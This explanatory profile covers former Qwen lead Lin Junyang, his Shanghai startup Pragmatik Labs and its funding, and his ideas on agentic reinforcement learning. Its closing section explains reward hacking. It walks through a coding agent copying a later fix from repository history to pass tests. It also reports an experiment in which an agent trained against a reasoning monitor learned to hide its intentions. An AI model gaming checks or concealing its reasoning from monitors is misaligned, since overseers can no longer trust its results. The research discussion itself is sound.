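So the departures did not stop the releases, and Alibaba did not abandon outside developers. It is harder to tell whether the departures caused a delay, because nobody outside Alibaba knows when these models would have appeared had Lin stayed, and some of the work on them may have begun under him. Version numbers are not a reliable measure of progress, since a company can choose them freely. A fair test would compare Qwen with its closest rivals on the same benchmarks before and after March. The investor was also imagining the loss of a whole group, but most of the core team of more than 100 people may well have stayed.

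The shortage of computing power may have eased too. In November, TechNode reported that Alibaba was using its own chips to train the next generation of Qwen.

### What Lin has announced about Pragmatik Labs

Investors and large companies had contacted Lin before he left Alibaba, according to LatePost, and an AI executive at ByteDance told 36Kr that Lin was worth at least $100 million. Investors were asking one another for an introduction to him that spring, according to 投资界, while Lin wrote on WeChat that he really needed a rest.

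Early on August 12, Beijing time, he announced on X that he had founded Pragmatik Labs in Shanghai to develop "next-generation" agents for the digital and physical worlds. He named four backers: the venture capital firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG (formerly Sequoia China), which led the round, the internet company Tencent, and the Shanghai Future Industries Fund. Dina (2026) reports in *The man who built Qwen has a new lab* that the Shanghai government provides all of the fund's 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion. The city set up the fund in 2024 to invest over at least 15 years.

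The name comes from pragmatics, the subject that drew Lin to linguistics, and he wrote that it "just means being back to where it happens". The company's Chinese name, 语用科技, also refers to pragmatics. Lin also gave it a practical meaning, reflecting his belief that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work) should solve real problems and create value.

According to 智东西 and APPSO, the company's website divides the agents into two kinds. Digital agents would do office work, help run businesses and handle industrial workflows. Physical agents would adapt to real surroundings and carry out long tasks in them. The technical starting point for both is a system that can reason, use tools, learn from feedback and coordinate its actions.

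The site also promises to put research into use quickly and let the results guide what comes next. It invites applications from people who want to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) that has lasting value to humanity.

There is a reasonable argument for developing the two kinds together. 字母AI's *林俊旸追上李飞飞* (2026), a column on the business site TMTPost, suggests that Lin sees them as the same problem in different environments. An office agent reads a screen, operates software and changes its plan when something fails, and a robot similarly observes a room, moves an arm and corrects the movement using its sensors. But the robot also needs perception and spatial reasoning, and Dina says the physical half is the expensive one.

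Lin has not said what physical agents he intends to make. 字母AI mentions robots, robotic arms and self-driving vehicles. According to 投资界, The Information reported in June that the lab would focus on embodied AI (AI that controls a body such as a robot) and world models, which predict how surroundings will change after an action. Lin's announcement was broader and gave digital agents equal weight.

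### Money, ownership and results so far

China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) cites registry data showing that the main operating company of Lin's startup in China dates from May 13, 2026. Lin is its legal representative. He owned all of it in June, according to 投资界, but by August it had ten shareholders.

The valuations are less certain, because Lin disclosed none when he announced the first round. In the spring, The Information reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that he was seeking several hundred million dollars at a valuation of about $2 billion. By mid-June, the Chinese press was relaying reports that the round had closed at that valuation, with $100 million each from HSG and Gaorong and $20 million from Tencent. Some later reports date the round to August, when Lin made it public. Gaorong confirmed the investment then but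 gave no details.

These figures roughly match the ownership shares that 字母AI reports. At a valuation of $2 billion, $100 million buys 5%, so the two lead investors would together own 10% and Tencent would own 1%. The column puts the outside investors' total at 12%, which would leave about 1% for the Shanghai fund. Lin would control the other 88%, directly and through related entities.

On November 20, Bloomberg reported a second round at a $5 billion valuation, two and a half times the earlier one. Its sources asked not to be named, and only one of them identified the new investors as HyT Capital, CDH Investments and the carmaker Geely, according to 新浪财经's *阿里前AI核心人物所创企业估值翻倍至50亿美元* (2026). Neither the company nor the three investors had responded to requests for comment when 凤凰网's *林俊旸AI公司完成新融资* (2026) relayed the story.

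The round reportedly raised only tens of millions of dollars, which at that valuation buys less than 2% of the company. A few investors' willingness to pay a high price for a small stake is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay for the whole business. 字母AI suspects that the price is somewhat inflated and points to Manus, which makes digital agents. Manus already had roughly $100 million in annual recurring revenue when Meta bought it for about $2 billion, in a deal that was later cancelled.

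Pragmatik had no revenue and had not released a product by November 23, according to the same column. It also doesn't appear to have published any research, and the reports on its funding name no staff except Lin. For now, investors are mostly relying on his record at Qwen.

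## What has he said in public about AI, and where?

Lin's public statements from before he announced Pragmatik Labs are the best guide to his ideas about agents. He set out most of these ideas between June 2025 and March 2026, in two talks, a panel discussion and an essay.

### X and GitHub

At Alibaba, Lin used his X account, @JustinLin610, to announce models, talk to developers and recruit staff. When Elon Musk praised the small Qwen3.5 models there in March 2026, Lin replied to him. Lin was still posting recruitment messages online in late February, days before he resigned, according to the summary of Caixin Global's profile. He also broke some company news himself. 智东西 says he disclosed a robotics team in October 2025.

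While he was still at Alibaba, Lin wrote on his GitHub profile that he was working on OpenDevin and "being the evangelist as well". OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands, is an open-source agent that writes and edits code. He had pinned it to his profile beside three Alibaba projects, Qwen2.5, OFA and Chinese CLIP. At the time, OpenDevin had about 33,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and Qwen2.5 had 9,000. His profile directed anyone who wanted to reach him to his X account.

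Lin became Qwen's best-known voice abroad, probably because he posted on X in English under his own name. X is blocked in mainland China, so his posts mostly reached foreign developers. He also met people through OpenDevin who build tools on top of models and need to choose which model to use.

Some user feedback changed the models. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, an abridged translation of a January forum, includes several of his examples. Korean acquaintances who were building a model called Solar told him they hadn't used Qwen because it understood no Korean. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem easy to fix. Friends in Pakistan kept asking for Urdu. Other users noticed that when Qwen's image editor removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture moved slightly, which ruins the result for precise work. The team made this the main fix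 in the editor's next version.

### The research plan of June 2025

Lin spoke about Qwen's future at the AI Engineer World's Fair, a conference for developers. He ended by listing four things the team wanted to do, according to AI Engineer's transcript.

He began with pretraining, which he thought still had a lot of room to improve, though he said others disagreed. He said the team had good data it had not yet used and other data it had not cleaned properly, and that it could also add images, sound and synthetic (model-generated) data. He also raised the possibility of using reinforcement learning during pretraining, which normally consists of predicting the next token.

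He also wanted to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning, especially for long tasks in which the model gets feedback from its environment. His example was tidying a computer desktop, where the model reasons about which tool to use, uses it, checks the result and continues reasoning until the files are in order.

Work of this kind produces a lot of text for the model to keep track of, so the context, or the amount of text a model can take into account at once, has to grow. The first Qwen3 models handled 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. Lin promised at least a million for most Qwen models by the end of 2025, then ten million, and eventually unlimited context. By January 2026, he said, the team had passed one million and had reached several million internally. He didn't say how many of the models could do this.

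The last item was handling more kinds of input and output. Lin said this may not make a model more intelligent but does make it more useful. An agent that operates a computer through its windows and buttons is almost impossible to build if it cannot see the screen. He also wanted a single model that could understand and generate images, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

He summed up the plan as a move from training models to training agents. He also changed the title of his January talk from "Towards a Generalist Model" to "Towards a Generalist Agent" because an agent can use tools on its own, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026).

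### Why release so many sizes?

In his 2025 talk, Lin said that every model size had users. He said the smallest models were good for testing, the 4-billion-parameter model could run on a phone, and the 32-billion-parameter model suited people who wanted to try reinforcement learning themselves.

In January he explained how the team came to release small models. It lacked the resources to run every pretraining experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it used one with 1.8 billion. A younger colleague suggested releasing it. Lin didn't see the point, since in 2023 the model was almost unusable. The colleague said that many master's and doctoral students lacked the hardware to experiment on anything larger, and that a small model would let them graduate on time. Phone makers then said that 7 billion was too big for them and 1.8 billion too small, so the team made a model in between.

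In Wallstreetcn's rough translation of the talk, Lin regrets that he did not push for the release of the team's largest model, which had more than a trillion parameters, although he very much wanted to.

### The 20% forecast

Lin gave a talk at AGI-Next, a forum that Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held in Beijing on January 10, 2026. He then joined a panel with Zhipu's founder Tang Jie, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, and Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years.

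Lin called this a dangerous question and first talked about the difficulties. When Li pressed him, he answered, in ChinaTalk's translation, "I think it's 20%", and added that this was already very optimistic. The freer translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* has the same figure and comment. Wallstreetcn's introduction presents the 20% as an upper limit and applies it to leading the next "paradigm" in AI, but the full exchange supports neither change.

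His main reason was computing power. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, but he was more concerned about how each side used it. OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research for the next generation of models, while his own team used most of its supply just to deliver what it had already promised. He also thought wealthy Americans were more willing to take risks. They had kept investing in electric cars when the early ones had leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and he believed wealthy people in China would not have.

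He saw some advantage in having few processors, because it forces a team to design its algorithms and computing systems to fit each other, which a team with plenty has little reason to do. He hoped that Chinese companies might go further and design a model and a chip together, though he had already missed one chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, the time it takes to produce a chip. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba. He deeply regretted not having pursued the matter, since models were still Transformers.

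Yao was more optimistic, calling the probability "quite high". He argued that Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric cars. But he agreed with Lin that few people in China were willing to bet on unproven ideas. The two differed mainly over how much this matters. Yao's optimism is reasonable if an AI company can take the lead by improving on known methods, but Lin's lower figure makes more sense if the company has to find the next method first.

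### Agents that act without being asked

On the same panel, Lin predicted that the next major change would be models that learn by themselves and show more initiative. Today's models need a person to prompt them, but he imagined one that decides what to do based on its surroundings. Users would give it a vague, general task and leave it alone for a long time, so it would have to make its own decisions and improve as it worked.

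He expected AI to improve quickly at computer tasks in 2026, but thought the following three to five years would be more interesting because agents would begin to act in the physical world. He gave the example of drug research, where a model can suggest a molecule but a person still has to run the experiment, and companies often hire outside workers to do it. An agent that directed laboratory robots could get the results itself and continue from there. Seven months later, he announced a similar combination of digital and physical agents at Pragmatik Labs.

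He also thought AI would soon be able to train AI. He watched his colleagues train models every day and felt they would be replaced quickly. He considered understanding users a harder problem. A shopping site can count clicks and purchases to see whether its recommendations work, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an assistant involved in every part of a person's life. Memory had not solved this problem. A model that remembers past events and keeps using the user's name does not seem very clever, he said, and he expected real progress to take at least another year.

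### From longer thinking to acting

Lin developed these ideas in his essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. 陈 (2026), in *腾讯跟投阿里千问前负责人，林俊旸相信AGI“应以此为目标”*, dates it to March, after his resignation.

Lin starts by saying that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 taught the field that reinforcement learning works on a large scale only when the rewards are reliable. If people rate the answers, a model may learn to sound plausible. In mathematics, logic and programming, a computer can check the answers, so the model learns to give correct ones.

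These models improved by thinking for longer, but Lin doubts that this can go on indefinitely. He thinks a very long chain of reasoning may be a sign that the model cannot set priorities. In his 2025 talk, he reported that extra thinking had roughly doubled Qwen3's score on a mathematics competition. But QVQ, a Qwen model that reasons about images, improved only from 43.5% to 48.1% on a visual mathematics test when its limit rose from 4,000 to 24,000 tokens.

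His alternative is what he calls agentic thinking, which means thinking in order to act. A programmer who is unsure whether some code works will usually run it, and Lin wants models to do the same. The model has to decide when to stop thinking and try something, which tool to use, what to make of an incomplete result and how to change its plan after a failure. A model cannot learn this from a fixed list of questions and answers, because what it sees next depends on what it has just done. It needs an environment that responds to its actions, such as a web browser, a terminal or a simulated office system.

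Lin thinks that researchers should care about environments as much as they used to care about data. A good environment is realistic, stable and varied, gives useful feedback and is hard to cheat. He notes that some startups already specialise in building them.

Training in such environments strains computing systems. When a model solves a mathematics problem, the processors generate text almost continuously and a quick check follows. But a coding agent has to wait while its program runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, a technical blog post by mesuvash on the same subject, puts a typical wait for tests at 5 to 30 seconds. If the model needs 10 seconds to write a change and the tests take 30, a processor that handles one attempt at a time is idle for three quarters of the time. The part of the system that updates the model also has to wait for finished attempts to learn from.

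Lin proposes separating the two parts more cleanly, so that agents can work at their own pace while training continues on whatever they have finished. Zhipu had reached a similar conclusion. Tang told the January forum that the company had built a system to run its reinforcement learning tasks independently of one another because they varied so much in length.

mesuvash adds a difficulty that Lin doesn't discuss, which is working out which actions deserve the reward. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has a model try the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average for the group:

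Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std(r) is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful one gets an A of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. This works well for a single answer. But an agent may take 50 actions before it receives any reward, and all 50 then get the same A, including mistakes it later corrected.

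### Objections to the argument

Tang's remarks at the forum raise a more basic problem for Lin's plan. Zhipu also relied on tasks that a computer can check, but Tang said these were gradually running out. A program can test whether a web page works, but a person still has to judge whether it looks good. Better environments alone do not solve this, because somebody has to define success in each one. Tang also thought the returns from further reinforcement learning were already shrinking, while Lin told the same panel that the method was at an early stage and that nobody had yet used it fully.

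Lin also predicts in his essay that much of a system's intelligence will come from how several agents work together, with one planning the work and others carrying out parts. mesuvash is more cautious, noting that in early 2026 the best agents mostly ran a simple loop with few tools, and that elaborate groups of agents often lost more through coordination than they gained. Anthropic's agent for SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, solved 72% to 80% of the tasks with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

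Lin and mesuvash disagree less than they seem to. Both say one agent can usefully delegate parts of a large job, partly because this keeps its own context free of clutter. mesuvash also accepts that the advantage of simple designs may come from the tools available at the time. Lin was predicting where the field would go, so results from early 2026 do not refute him.

### Reward hacking and safety

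Lin's most specific writing on safety is about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut that does not accomplish the intended task. He calls it "the hardest challenge" in training agents. For example, a model that can search the web might look up the answers to its training problems, and a coding agent might "exploit future information in a repository".

He does not explain the second example, but it can result from the usual way of making coding tasks. Suppose programmers fixed a bug in June. To turn it into a training task, researchers restore the program to its state in May, ask the agent to repair it, and run the tests written for the real fix. A repository normally stores the program's whole history, so if the researchers forget to delete the later entries, the agent can find the June fix and copy it.

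The tests pass and the agent receives the full reward without understanding the bug. Under GRPO, if one attempt copies the fix and three honest attempts fail, the copy gets 1.73 and the honest attempts get −0.58 each, so training would make copying more common. The agent's scores would rise, but it would be no better at repairing a new bug, which has no existing fix to copy. Lin warns that such leaks can make a model "look superhuman while actually training it to cheat".

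Deleting the later history would close this gap, but every new tool may open another. Lin expects the next serious obstacles in research to include environment design, the reliability of grading programs, and protection against cheating. Punishing a model for visible signs of cheating can backfire. mesuvash describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model read a coding agent's reasoning and was at first good at catching reward hacking. When the researchers added this monitoring to training, the agent learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

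At the January forum, Lin said that if models start to act on their own initiative, he would worry more about what they do than about what they say. His example was a model that decides to throw a bomb into a conference hall. He compared training such a model to bringing up a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (Du, 2026) reports this as a call for much stronger "AI safety education", so that autonomous systems act in line with human values. Lin did not say how to provide this education, and he still considered learning through independent action an important next step.

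In his 2025 talk, the essay and his answers on the panel, he does not discuss government regulation, the misuse of open-weight models or whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. He may have done so elsewhere.

The Qwen team also made Qwen3Guard, a set of models that check user requests and AI answers for unsafe content. Lin was the team's technical lead, but it is unclear how much he contributed to this work. In his January talk, he mentioned guardrails only briefly, as one of the services the team provided for Alibaba Cloud's varied customers.
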